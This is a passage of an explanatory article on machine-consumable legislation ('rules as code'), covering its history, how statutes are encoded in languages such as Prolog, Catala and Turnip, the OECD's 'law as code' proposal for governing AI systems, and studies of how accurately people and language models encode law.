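# Machine-consumable legislation and the governance of autonomous AI systems

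## What machine-consumable legislation is

Machine-consumable legislation is law in a form that a computer can process as rules. A government publishes it alongside the ordinary legal text or, in a few proposals, instead of it. Legislative drafters, tax and benefits officials, software developers and computer scientists work on the idea under several overlapping names, of which "rules as code" is the best known. Much of the practical work so far concerns tax and social security, where software already does the routine calculations. In 2026 the OECD gave the idea a further purpose, which is to provide a basis for AI systems to operate within the law.

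Matthew Waddington, who drafts laws for the government of Jersey, set out the idea for fellow drafters in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2019). One of his examples is a rule that anyone with taxable income above £10,000 pays 20% income tax on the part above that sum.

As plain text on a website, this rule is a string of characters. A computer can display it and find it in a search for "income tax", but can do little else with it.

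Mark-up adds labels to the text, usually in XML. One label might identify the sentence as subsection (1) of section 12, and another might give the date from which the wording applies. A program can then fetch the version in force on a given day, or carry out an amendment that replaces one word with another throughout an article, but it cannot work out anyone's tax from the labels alone. The United Kingdom and New Zealand publish their statutes in this form. Akoma Ntoso is an international mark-up standard for legislation. Its second version became an approved standard in October 2026, according to its co-editor Vergottini.

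For that, somebody has to write the rule as code:

```
if income > 10000:
    tax = 0.20 * (income - 10000)
else:
    tax = 0
```

With an income of £25,000 the program returns £3,000, and with £9,000 it returns £0. A tax office can use the same code to send out bills, an adviser can put it in an online calculator, and an economist can change 10,000 to 12,000 and add up the lost revenue. The code is incomplete, though, because "income" here means taxable income, which other provisions define, and a coder has to translate those provisions too.

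Legislation is *machine-readable* when mark-up lets a computer identify its parts, such as section numbers and dates, but not interpret them. It is *machine-consumable* when a computer can use at least the logic of a rule, meaning its conditions and their consequences. It is *machine-executable* when a computer can run it on the facts of a case and produce a result, as with the tax code above.

A rule can be consumable without any arithmetic. In another of Waddington's examples, a regulator may register a person who has paid a fee and who either has the regulator's approval or holds a certificate from an overseas regulator. A coder can reduce this to "(approved or foreign certificate) and fee paid". A program with that structure can put the questions to a user one at a time and stop as soon as the answer is certain. Waddington tried it on an imaginary company with a foreign certificate, no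 approval and no receipt for the fee, which fails. He also pointed out that his coded version had changed the rule. Under the statute, the regulator *may* register the person, which leaves the regulator a choice, whereas the coded version concludes that the person *is eligible*.

Writers do not all distinguish readable, consumable and executable legislation in the same way. Jersey's Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP), which Waddington leads, treats them as points on a spectrum. At the low end, a computer picks out the if-then structure of a provision to help a person read it. At the high end, a benefits system pays a claimant by bank transfer, or a self-driving car has a limiter that enforces the speed limit. The project places its own work at the low end.

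### Coding old law and drafting new law

Most coded law today is a translation made after enactment. Parliament passes an act, and then the tax office, the regulator, the software firm and the bank each read it and write their own coded version. Waddington complains that they all duplicate each other's work. Each new translation can add mistakes, and copying an existing one can repeat its mistakes. Few of the results are public, so nobody checks them against one another. A coder who finds a gap or a contradiction can only choose an interpretation, because the text is already law.

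In co-drafting, a coder works beside the legislative drafter before the law is enacted, and both put questions to the official whose policy it is. Waddington compares this, though not exactly, with Canada, Wales and the European Union, where drafters produce a law in two or more languages at once. Co-drafting appeals to drafters because it reveals logical faults while they can still fix them, such as two definitions that depend on each other, or a clause that forbids a body to do something that later clauses regulate at length. However, a specialist coder is one more person to pay and coordinate, and expecting every drafter to learn the coder's trade is asking a lot. Waddington was drawn to a third possibility, a tool simple enough for drafters to use without feeling that they were programming, much as accountants use spreadsheets.

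### Rules, standards and open texture

Lawyers often contrast rules with standards. A rule, such as the £10,000 threshold, sets out in advance which facts count and what follows from them. A standard names a quality or an outcome, and someone must judge case by case whether conduct meets it. The law of self-defence is a standard because it allows "reasonable" force, and no list of facts can settle beforehand what will be reasonable in a particular struggle.

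Many advocates of rules as code conclude that they should not encode standards. CRLP disagrees because a judgement can be one more input. The code can record that the jury acquits if it accepts that the force was reasonable and convicts if it does not. Waddington describes how a benefits office might work this way. The computer checks that the form is complete and that the applicant's income is under the limit. It then passes the applicant's account of why they are a "fit and proper person" to an official, who reads it and enters yes or no. The computer then issues either the payment or a refusal letter that explains the right of appeal. This seems right, but the code only marks where a judgement has to happen. A system that runs with no official at that point needs to get the yes or no from somewhere else.

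Open texture is a different difficulty, and it affects rules as well as standards. A word has open texture when its application is clear in some cases but unsettled in others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the term familiar with the example of a rule that bars vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a dictionary will not settle whether roller skates or toy cars are. CRLP points out that somebody must judge whether the facts fit the ordinary meaning of *any* English word that a statute leaves undefined. This is largely why coders have favoured tax and benefits, where computerised registers supply many of the inputs.

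Legislation can leave gaps even when it uses numbers. A team in New South Wales coded a grant for parents of children aged four and a half to eighteen, and Waddington used the case to show that "half" a year can be hard to define. People agree that a child born on 12 January is six months old on 12 July, even though months differ in length. But a child born on 31 August has no matching date six months later, because there is no 31 February. Most people would choose the last day of February, but Waddington was less confident that the law would be read that way without an explicit rule. A drafter can reasonably leave the point open, since a court could decide it if necessary and no parent is likely to sue over a couple of days' delay. The coder has to specify a date, while trying not to add a rule that the legislature never made. Waddington had no ready answer, but he did not think the problem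 was fatal to the project. For a small grant it surely isn't, but it would matter much more if the same kind of gap decided a criminal penalty.

### From normalised drafting to rules as code

People wanted to bring logic into legislative drafting before there were computers that could use it. In *Symbolic Logic*, Layman Allen (1957) proposed a compromise between ordinary prose and logicians' notation that any careful reader could follow. Two decades later, Allen and Engholm (1978) described a developed version in *Normalized Legal Drafting and the Query Method*. A normalised statute keeps its content but simplifies and standardises the syntax that joins its propositions ("if", "and", "or" and "unless"). They claimed that human readers could read such documents faster and more accurately. Tennessee later enacted some normalised statutes, and Gray reported on the experience in *How Expert Systems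 in Legislative Drafting Might Influence the Law*.

In the 1980s computer scientists went further and turned the logic into programs that computers could run. The best-known result is a 1986 paper that translated the British Nationality Act into a logic program, a set of if-then statements from which a computer draws conclusions. Several follow-ups came later. Meanwhile, government departments and commercial firms built tax and benefits software for their own use. None of this work changed how legislatures wrote law.

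The current movement dates from early 2018, when a small group of New Zealand officials spent three weeks studying machine-consumable legislation. The group brought together tax-rule specialists, legislative drafters, a policy analyst and a borrowed software developer, and its findings appeared in the New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018). The report defined "machine consumable" as having certain types of rules, such as a calculation or the eligibility criteria for a benefit, available in a "code or code-like form" that software can use. The group then diagrammed the concepts and decisions in two existing acts, one on rebates of local property tax and one on holiday pay. From the rebate diagrams, it wrote the same rule as statutory text, structured English and working code.

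Under the statute, a person qualifies for the rebate if, on the relevant date, they are a ratepayer, the property is residential and they usually live there. The New Zealand team's code joins the three conditions with "and", as the text does, but includes no date, so whoever supplies the three answers has to know which day they refer to. The trial was deliberately simple, and a production system would presumably handle dates, but the omission is an easy one to make. The team had more trouble with the holiday-pay act, which entitles employees to four weeks' leave, because they found that "week" has no obvious meaning for an employee without a regular working pattern.

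The team's first finding was that it is hard to extract machine-consumable rules from law not written for that use. They also thought some law was not worth coding, such as a provision that sets up a public body, because it takes effect once and software will never need to apply it. Better candidates were calculations, factual tests of eligibility, and repeated procedures, such as the 14 steps that regulations require before anyone can certify raw milk as fit to drink. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, called legislation as code the most transformative idea to come out of that year's summit of digitally advanced governments.

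Waddington's 2019 article brought the idea from digital teams to the people who write statutes. He presented it as a combination of two existing tools, software containing legal rules and mark-up identifying the parts of a statute. Each new law would come with a single coded version of its relevant provisions, which the government would endorse in some way and offer to any developer. He did not endorse claims that AI would soon read the whole statute book, and he urged colleagues to take part mainly so that programmers who misunderstood legislation would not design machine-consumable legislation without them.

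A year later, *Cracking the code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), brought the movement an international audience. It distinguished two senses of "rules as code". The first is an output, meaning any coded version of a rule, which business software had contained for years. The second, which the paper focused on, is a way of making rules in which government produces an official machine-consumable version alongside the natural-language text from the first draft. Mohun and Roberts hoped that each version would influence the other and that the two would match closely, provision by provision, a property known as isomorphism. They acknowledged that early projects had mostly coded existing law and that they knew of no government using the approach at scale.

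The term "rules as code" has since come to be used more broadly. CRLP observes that many people who now say they do it want efficient ways to encode the many existing statutes, and have little to do with new bills.

### The OECD's "law as code"

In July 2026 the OECD opened a consultation on a narrower idea, which it calls "law as code". The term covers authoritative law in force that the state turns into machine-executable form and provides as shared public infrastructure, with links back to the legal text. This excludes a bank's private compliance software and code for a bill that parliament has not yet passed. The definition no longer includes co-drafting, which was central to the 2020 version, but it doesn't prevent governments from working that way.

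The OECD also limits the code's role. The legal text remains binding, and the code does not change the law, affect its interpretation or decide individual cases. Points that need discretion or evaluation stay visible as such, so that nobody silently converts them into fixed rules. Austrian politicians have drawn similar limits. A parliamentary committee voted on 30 September 2026 to ask the government for a report on the approach. News.at's *Law as Code* (2026) describes a plan in which the text stays binding and people keep the decisions that involve discretion.

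Code probably cannot leave interpretation so untouched. A programmer who decides when a child born on 31 August turns four and a half has interpreted the statute, and such a choice can be kept visible only if somebody notices it. Every agency that uses the shared version will apply that reading until a court rejects it.

The OECD is raising the matter now because of AI. It argues that as AI systems become able to perform tasks of the state, governments need to decide how legal limits and institutional responsibility will apply to them. It says coded law could give those systems a stable and verifiable basis for acting lawfully, and that AI may also make it possible to encode and maintain law on a scale that was previously too difficult.

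Much here is still conjecture, and how much of it proves right depends on the answers to three questions. Does coded law make AI systems more compliant than ordinary legal text does? Who gains interpretive authority, the power to settle what a legal rule means, when machines act on a version that engineers wrote? And who is accountable when that version is wrong? In 2019, Waddington thought it unlikely that any government would agree to pay damages to people who lost money by relying on its code.

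## How a statute is turned into code

Encoding a statute takes a long series of small decisions, many of which settle what the law means. Teams usually start by choosing provisions and finish by testing the code on cases, though their methods differ. The 20% tax on income above £10,000, treated here as section 12(1) of an invented tax act, is simple enough to follow through every step.

### Choosing provisions and listing concepts

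The coder first decides what to encode. Section 12(1) is an obvious choice, along with the definition of "taxable income". It helps if the statute depends little on other law. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and too new to have any case law. They translated about 50 of its 73 pages, leaving out mostly repeals, offences, amendments to other acts and decisions at a minister's discretion.

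The coder then lists the concepts that the rule relies on, including any that the text leaves unstated. Section 12(1) mentions a person, an income and a tax. It does not mention a tax year, but nobody can work out the bill without knowing which twelve months of income to count. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, met the same difficulty in section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The section relies on periods of ownership and on different types of tax return without setting out what either consists of. Catala, the programming language they designed for statutes, makes the coder declare such things before writing any rule:

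```
declaration structure Taxpayer:
  data taxable_income content money
  data tax_year content integer
  data registered_carer content boolean
```

Even a list like this can add interpretations that the legislation does not contain. Waddington warned of this risk in formal schemes of concepts in a 2023 article for the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel.

### Atoms, conditions and consequences

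The next step is to break the text into basic propositions, each either true or false in a given case. Coders who use Turnip, a language for legal rules, call these propositions *atoms*. An atom might be "the person is a registered carer". In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained people to translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into Turnip, and they often divided the same words differently. The act allows fair dealing with a work for "research or study". One coder turned the phrase into a single atom, while another wrote eight. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single atom risked hiding a legally important distinction. Witt and colleagues recommend dividing the text finely at first and merging atoms later, though they accept that a coder can split too much.

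The coder then joins the atoms into conditions and consequences. Drafters often leave out the word "if". "A person who drives must wear a seat belt" has the same logic as "if a person drives, the person must wear a seat belt". Waddington argues that even a definition can take this form, since something counts as the defined thing if and only if it meets the description. Other connecting words, such as "unless", are ambiguous, and the coder has to choose one reading for the program. Layman Allen noticed this problem in an American patent statute, and *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) sets out his two readings. "Y unless X" may mean only that Y follows when X is absent, or it may also mean that Y does *not* follow when X is present.

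Section 12(1) is easier. Its condition is a taxable income above £10,000 and its consequence is a sum of money, so a single formula covers both:

tax = 0.20 × max(0, income − 10,000)

The "max" takes the larger of the two numbers, which stops the formula from giving a negative tax on an income of £9,000. On £14,500, the taxable excess is £4,500 and the tax is £900.

### Adding exceptions

Suppose the invented act has two more subsections. Under section 12(2), subsection (1) does not apply to a registered carer. Under section 12(3), subsection (2) does not apply to a carer whose taxable income is above £50,000. A carer on £14,500 therefore pays nothing, and a carer on £60,000 pays 20% of £50,000, which is £10,000.

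Statutes usually have this shape, with the general rule first and the exceptions after it. The exceptions may come pages later. In section 121, the general rule exempts the profit on a home, the next subsection caps the exemption at $250,000, and a further paragraph substitutes $500,000 for some married couples. Programmers often work the other way round. As Merigoux and colleagues point out, in many programming languages one lists the most specific cases first and ends with a catch-all. A programmer who keeps to the order of the statute could write this:

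```
if income > 10000:
    tax = 0.20 * (income - 10000)
elif registered_carer:
    tax = 0
else:
    tax = 0
```

Here `elif` means "otherwise, if". For a carer on £14,500, the first condition is true, so the program charges £900 and never reaches the exception. The only carers who reach it have incomes of £10,000 or less, and they would owe nothing anyway.

Moving the carer test to the top fixes this case, but then subsection (3) has to go above it, and the code runs in the reverse order of the text. Another fix is to write the exception into the general rule, so that tax is due if income is above £10,000 *and the person is not an exempt carer*. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), Kowalski showed how to do this systematically. The British Nationality Act lets a minister deprive people of citizenship in two situations, but a later subsection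 forbids this unless the minister is satisfied that it would not be conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. Kowalski deleted the prohibition and copied its condition into both permissive rules. The resulting program is simple to run, but he acknowledged that the original form states the problem more naturally. The original form is also easier to maintain, since a new exception can be added without changing the old rules.

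A defeasible rule avoids the rewriting. It holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it, and the coder states separately which rule is stronger. In Turnip the three subsections would look roughly like this:

```
s12_1: taxableIncome > 10000 => [O]payTax
s12_2: registeredCarer => [E]payTax
s12_3: registeredCarer & taxableIncome > 50000 => [O]payTax

s12_2 >> s12_1
s12_3 >> s12_2
```

`[O]` marks an obligation, `[E]` marks an exemption, and `>>` means "is stronger than". For a carer on £14,500, the first two rules both apply and conflict, and the exemption prevails. For a carer on £60,000, all three rules apply, and rule s12_3 defeats the exemption, so the obligation stands and the formula gives the amount.

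Defeasible rules are also useful when the law has a gap. If a later amendment made everyone who lets property pay the tax, without mentioning carers, a carer who lets out a room would fall under two conflicting provisions, and nothing in the text would rank them. A plain program would apply whichever provision the programmer put first. Turnip's logic draws no conclusion until somebody states a priority. That is inconvenient for a tax office that has to send bills, but it at least alerts someone to the conflict.

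### Links, dates and tests

Each coded rule should link to its provision. The labels `s12_1` to `s12_3` do this, a small example of isomorphism between code and text. When parliament amends section 12(2), the coder knows which rule to change. The program can also show a carer that no tax is due because of section 12(2). Catala goes further by keeping text and code in one document, with each piece of code directly under the words it translates.

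Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2021), in *Representing legislative Rules as Code*, want code to follow a rule's wording, not the coder's view of its effect. In their language, yscript, each numbered subdivision becomes a rule in nearly its original English. They regard even the label "obligation" as an interpretation. However, leaving the label out can lose a duty. The Copyright Act lists matters "to which regard shall be had", and the word "shall" imposes a duty on whoever decides whether a dealing is fair. One of the three coders in the Australian experiment wrote those matters as plain facts, without the duty. Copying the words keeps interpretation out of the code only if a person will read and interpret them later.

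Some statutory wording can't be translated one-to-one into rules in code. The British Nationality Act, for example, refers to people who would have become citizens "but for" having died. Drafters use such phrases to avoid repeating a long list of conditions. To encode this one, Sergot and colleagues had to work out the whole list and write separate rules for the living and the dead, which they called extremely tedious.

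Dates need care because both the law and the facts change. If parliament raises the threshold from £10,000 to £12,000 starting with the 2028 tax year, someone on £14,500 owes £500 for 2028, but a late bill for 2027 must still come to £900. Overwriting 10,000 with 12,000 would make bills for earlier years wrong, so the coder has to keep both versions of the rule, give each its dates of validity, and have the program choose between them by tax year, not by the day it runs.

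Facts can also change over time. The nationality team first wrote rules about whether one person "is a parent of" another. Then they reached a section that made some children legitimate when their parents later married, so a man could legally become a father years after the birth. They had to add a date to the parent relation and revise every rule that used it. Section 121 is harder still, because a program has to apply an earlier paragraph to the facts of an earlier day. A widow or widower who sells the home within two years of the spouse's death can keep the $500,000 limit if the couple met its conditions immediately before the death.

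Finally, the coder tests the rules on cases. A lawyer should work out the expected answers from the text and from court decisions, without looking at the code. A first set for section 12, before the change of threshold, could be:

| Taxable income | Registered carer? | Expected result | Point under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | No | £0 | "Above" excludes the threshold itself |
| £14,500 | No | £900 | General rule |
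| £14,500 | Yes | £0 | Exemption |
| £50,000 | Yes | £0 | Upper limit of the exemption |
| £60,000 | Yes | £10,000 | Loss of the exemption |
| £14,500 | Not known | Ask | Missing fact |

Witt and colleagues advise testing as early as possible, ideally during coding. Passing a test shows that the code agrees with the testers' reading of the law, which may be wrong. Sergot and colleagues compared encoded law to the axioms of a mathematical theory. One can prove that a theorem follows from the axioms, but no equally rigorous method shows that the axioms are right, so coders have to proceed by trial and error.

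Language models can now write the first draft, but people still review and test it. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a trial on Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data. A version of ChatGPT-5 produced if-then rules and code from a single prompt. Lawyers then reviewed the rules, programmers reviewed the code, and another team wrote test cases. In one test case, a customer withdraws consent to marketing but the bank intends to keep using the data, and the program correctly finds that further processing would be unlawful.

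### The British Nationality Act program

The nationality project tested whether Prolog, a programming language based on logic, suited legislation. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated the act in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules. The team ran about 150 of them, covering how people acquire citizenship, on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

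Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In standard Prolog notation the rule looks something like this:

```
acquires_citizenship(X, Date, section_1_1) :-
    born_in_uk(X),
    born_on(X, Date),
    on_or_after_commencement(Date),
    parent_of(Z, X),
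    qualifies(Z, Date).

qualifies(Z, Date) :- british_citizen(Z, Date).
qualifies(Z, Date) :- settled_in_uk(Z, Date).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the capitalised words stand for any person or date. The last two lines give alternative ways for a parent to qualify.

Prolog works backwards from a question. To determine whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, the program looks for a rule that would make him one and tries to establish each condition in turn. It uses other rules where it can and otherwise prompts the user for facts, such as where Peter was born or who his father is. The user can ask why a fact is needed and, afterwards, how the program reached its answer. In the published example, Peter was born in the country on 3 May 1983, four months after the act took effect, and his father William was a citizen, so the program confirms that Peter was a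 citizen too.

The word "not" caused the first problem. Prolog treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails, a method known as *negation as failure*. This often suits exceptions, because it is natural to apply the general rule when nobody can show that a person falls within an exception. But the method is safe only under the closed-world assumption that anything the program cannot prove is false.

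Section 1(2) of the act breaks that assumption. It concerns newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Unless somebody shows the contrary, the law treats such a baby as born there to a parent who qualifies. The team's first version made the baby a citizen if the program could *not* show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. Suppose that nobody knows who the parents are, and that the program handles both uses of "not" in Prolog's way:

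1. It tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails.
2. It therefore concludes that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent.
3. It takes this as proof of the contrary, and so does not conclude that the baby is a citizen.

The program counted ignorance about the parents against the baby, but the act requires the opposite result, as its drafters intended.

Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule by spelling out what would prove the contrary. Someone must identify both parents and show that neither qualifies. If either is unknown, the baby is a citizen. To show that a known parent was not a citizen, the program would have had to rule out every route to citizenship in the act, and there were too many, so the team had it ask the user instead. They thought this was good enough for most practical purposes but not entirely satisfactory. If the parents turn up later and neither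 qualifies, the conclusion that the baby is a citizen must be withdrawn, but the team found that the act made no provision for a baby who had been a citizen until then.

The tax program can fail in the same way. Suppose it exempts carers whose names are on an official register and treats everyone else as not a carer. This works if the register is complete, but if it is three months behind, a new carer on £14,500 gets a bill for £900, because the program does not distinguish "not a carer" from "no record yet". Kowalski proposed that a program should treat a failure to prove something as showing that it is false only where somebody has expressly declared that the list of ways to prove it is complete. The nationality act contains such a declaration, since it provides that nobody can hold certain statuses except under its terms. For the carers' exemption, somebody would also have to vouch for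 the data in the register.

### What the different languages can express

In Akoma Ntoso mark-up, the carer exemption might look like this:

```
<subsection id="sec12-sub2">
  <num>(2)</num>
  <content>
    <p>Subsection (1) does not apply to a registered carer.</p>
  </content>
</subsection>
```

A separate layer of metadata can record that subsection (2) limits the scope of subsection (1). A program can then show the exemption to everyone who looks up the general rule, but it cannot determine whether a particular person is exempt. The labelling is slow and requires knowledge of both law and XML, which Ma and Wilson thought in 2021 was one reason so few had adopted the standard.

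LegalRuleML also uses XML, but it describes the rules themselves. It can express obligations and periods of time, and can link each rule to its provision (Graus, 2026, *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*). It is mainly a format for storing and exchanging rules, so a separate program has to do the reasoning. One group has converted LegalRuleML into a defeasible logic for that purpose.

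Decision tables are much easier for officials to read. The Dutch government's environmental permit portal makes daily use of Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for drawing them. In an example from Graus, the owner of a wind turbine must notify the authorities before building it if it generates electricity and has a rotor more than two metres across, unless it stands in the North Sea or belongs to a wind farm of three or more turbines. The portal asks four yes-or-no questions and looks up in the table whether the owner must notify.

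Each DMN table has a *hit policy*, which fixes what happens when more than one row matches. Under the policy called FIRST, the top matching row wins, and a coder who puts the general tax rule at the top repeats the mistake of the if-then program. Under UNIQUE, only one row may match, so the coder has to rearrange section 12 until nothing overlaps:

| Taxable income | Registered carer? | Tax |
|---|---|---|
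| £10,000 or less | Either | £0 |
| Above £10,000, up to £50,000 | No | 20% of the part above £10,000 |
| Above £10,000, up to £50,000 | Yes | £0 |
| Above £50,000 | Either | 20% of the part above £10,000 |

Readers can easily see that the table covers every combination. However, the table is not isomorphic to the statute, because its bottom row merges subsection (1) with subsection (3). An amendment to either subsection therefore means working out the rows again.

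Logic programs can handle longer chains of definitions than a table can easily show, but most lawyers find Prolog intimidating. Blawx, a web-based tool by the Canadian lawyer and programmer Jason Morris, lets users build rules from visual blocks. It runs on s(CASP), a relative of Prolog that lets a coder distinguish between what is false and what is only unproved, as the rule on abandoned babies required.

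Turnip implements Defeasible Deontic Logic, which adds obligations, permissions and prohibitions to defeasible rules. These operators are useful for representing breaches of the law. If a program contains the statement that everyone with an income above £10,000 pays tax, a person on £14,500 who has not paid contradicts it. Writing the rule as an obligation avoids the contradiction, because an obligation still holds when someone breaches it. The logic can also chain a second duty to the first, so that a person must pay the tax or, failing that, a penalty. A prohibition on doing something is an obligation not to do it, and an exemption is a permission not to do it. Waddington prefers to do without these operators and treats "a person must do X" as "a person who does not do X is in breach". This is simpler and may be enough for a program that only explains the law to a reader.

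Catala has no such operators, and its strength is calculation. Its designers built it on *default logic*, in which a conclusion holds if its conditions are met and nothing known is inconsistent with it. Like Turnip, it ranks rules that compete. The carer exemption could take this form:

```
scope IncomeTax:
  label section_12_1
  definition rate equals 20%

  exception section_12_1
  definition rate under condition
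    taxpayer.registered_carer
  consequence equals 0%
```

The coder specifies which rule the exception displaces, so both can stay in the order of the statute. A compiler then translates the Catala code into an ordinary programming language such as Python or C. Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the main steps of this translation are correct. The proof does not cover the coder's reading of the statute, so if the coder misreads it, the translated program will contain the same mistake. In their published introduction to Catala, its developers advise caution about automating anything other than tax or social benefits.

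None of these languages removes open texture, and neither do languages built for other purposes, such as the temporal logics researchers have used for traffic rules.

### Keeping judgement as a question

Coders can mark the places where a person must judge. Sergot and colleagues let their program give qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They handled discretion with an extra rule. One provision lets the minister extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so they wrote one rule for the ordinary limit and another for the longer one, which applies only if the minister has allowed it.

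In Turnip, the Australian coders put an asterisk in the description of any atom that needed human interpretation, sometimes with a note to consult the case law. Witt and colleagues wanted something more robust because a computer ignores notes in a description. Waddington's team turns each condition into a question by putting "Is it the case that" in front of the original words, so the person answering sees the statute's language rather than a programmer's paraphrase.

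Paraphrase is also a risk with language models. The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given", and in the PROLEG trial the model wrote a rule to explain the phrase. The legal reviewers found that the model had oversimplified the condition under which consent is not freely given.

Part of a provision can be lost when it is turned into code. Suppose that, under another provision, section 12(4), the tax office may reduce a person's tax if paying it in full would cause serious hardship. A careful coder would have the program ask an official first whether payment would cause serious hardship and then, if so, whether the office has decided to reduce the tax and by how much. The questions need to be separate because an official can accept that there is hardship and still refuse a reduction.

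A programmer in a hurry might write instead that the tax is zero for anyone with less than £200 a week after rent. This has the advantage that the program runs without an official and treats equal incomes equally. But a parent with £205 a week and a severely ill child gets no relief, while someone with £150 a week and £80,000 in savings pays no tax. The office can no longer reduce the tax in part or refuse to reduce it. If a court later decides that savings count, the code will give the same results until somebody changes it. In the code, the £200 also looks just like the £10,000 in section 12(1), although parliament set only the £10,000.

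A figure like this can still be useful as a rule of thumb. Sergot and colleagues considered drawing such rules from past cases but left them out of their program, partly because such rules cannot cover every case. It would be safer to encode the figure as a defeasible rule. Below £200, the program could suggest hardship and let an official disagree; above £200, it could still prompt for an answer. That rule should then link to the office's own guidance, not to section 12(4).

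## How accurately people and language models encode statutes

Researchers have run few experiments on how well people encode law. In the most detailed one, nearly every team got a settled point of law wrong, and most participants were happy to release their software anyway. Researchers have run many more experiments on language models. The best current models can write correct programs for some numerical rules, but their scores depend heavily on what the researcher checks the programs against.

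### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy provision

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams part of the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a web tool that members of the public could use to find out how it applied to them. Nine teams had one or two programmers, and the other six each paired a programmer with a law student who had some legal work experience. All fifteen teams finished before the five-hour limit.

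The provision lists debts that survive bankruptcy. The excerpt covers three kinds: debts from fraud and similar wrongs, family support such as child maintenance, and student loans. Nobody disputes that a court looks at each debt separately. The excerpt also contains a standard, "undue hardship". A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause such hardship to the debtor and the debtor's dependants, and American courts use two competing tests to decide this.

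Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice on the three kinds of debt, one built by a pair of programmers and the other by a mixed team. If a user owed both child support and a student loan, some tools asked about child support first, replied that bankruptcy would not help, and stopped without saying that a court might cancel the loan. Several teams of programmers also thought that people could escape debts from fraud by enrolling in a course, and built this into their tools. One participant remarked that it didn't seem right but was what the text appeared to say.

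The law students mostly understood the provision, but their teams made mistakes when the students passed it on to the programmers. A typical law student wrote an outline or a flowchart, which the programmer treated as final. The outlines often omitted what should happen after a "yes", or what to do about someone with more than one kind of debt. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the code worked and eventually wrote the instructions in an if-then form that the programmer could follow exactly.

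Six of the nine programmer teams asked users whether they would suffer "undue hardship", leaving laypeople to answer a question on which judges disagree. Two more borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase refers to hardship for employers. The last team left the exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to discharge in bankruptcy.

All six law students saw that the phrase was ambiguous. One referred users to a lawyer. The other five made the test stricter because they believed a computer needs a sharp line. Most federal courts ask, among other things, whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Many of the students replaced this standard with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. The £200 hardship figure in the invented tax act is the same substitution,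 but here people with legal training made it deliberately.

Escher and colleagues conclude that the tools overstated how strict the law is. That is true of hardship, but some other mistakes favoured the debtor. A person who believed the tools about fraud and enrolment would have expected relief that no court would give.

The participants did not notice these errors. Sixteen of the 19 programmers, and four of the six law students, would have put their tool on a public advice website. Fifteen programmers, but none of the law students, would have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official result of a case.

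The participants were students and recent graduates working for an afternoon, and the study warns against applying its results to companies that refine tax software over many years. It also cannot show that lawyers make no difference, because one success among the six teams with a lawyer in training and one among the nine without are too few to compare. But it weakens the common advice to encode only clear law and to put a lawyer on the team, since thirteen teams failed on the clear part, including five with a lawyer in training.

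### Trained coders

The three coders in the Australian copyright experiment had legal training and already worked together on a project about encoding law. In the first week they separately encoded four fair dealing exceptions, such as research and news reporting, and the average similarity between their versions was 4.27%. At the start of the second week they met for two hours and agreed on a shared list of atoms. They then separately encoded three other provisions, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. Average similarity rose to 57.64%.

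It is hard to know how much of this rise the meeting caused. The sample is tiny, the coders had a week's more practice, and the second set of provisions may have been easier to encode consistently. Witt and colleagues sensibly changed the provisions so that the coders would not become too familiar with one text, but as a result no provision was coded both with and without an agreed list. Shared vocabulary probably accounts for some of the increase too, because two people who read a section the same way can still write very different code if each invents their own terms.

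Coders can also agree and still be wrong. If all three had written "research or study" as a single atom, their code would have matched better without being any more accurate. They worked from the legislation alone, without case law, so even identical versions could have contradicted the courts. Witt and colleagues therefore want a separate check, called legal alignment, in which someone compares the code with the meaning that courts have given the text. A meeting about terms takes little effort and is still worth holding, but it mainly helps a team write code that fits together.

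Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) report a much more favourable figure, an average error rate of 6%, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*. They taught 30 people, 23 of them lawyers, the basics of Defeasible Deontic Logic and gave them a trial exercise. Only the 14 who completed it accurately went on to encode seven short texts each from Italian criminal and private law. A second group then tested the code on invented cases, and the coders corrected most mistakes almost at once.

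Encoding was slow, averaging about four seconds per character, or two hours per page. At the slowest pace recorded, a page would have taken nearly three hours. Cristani and colleagues estimate that encoding the whole Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours, or about 2,800 hours including the time to find, encode and run enough test cases.

The 6% comes only from people who had passed a test that more than half of the recruits failed. The same group encoded both the laws and the test cases, which Cristani and colleagues acknowledge probably kept errors down. The tests also left out some of the hardest questions. In one case, a man poisons his abusive brother with arsenic. The person who encoded the case wrote one rule that buying and using the arsenic amounts to premeditation, and another that it amounts to using poison. Either leads to life imprisonment, and the program reached that result.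 In a real trial the two sides might argue for days about premeditation, but here the encoder had already decided it.

### Dutch permits, European data law and American breach notices

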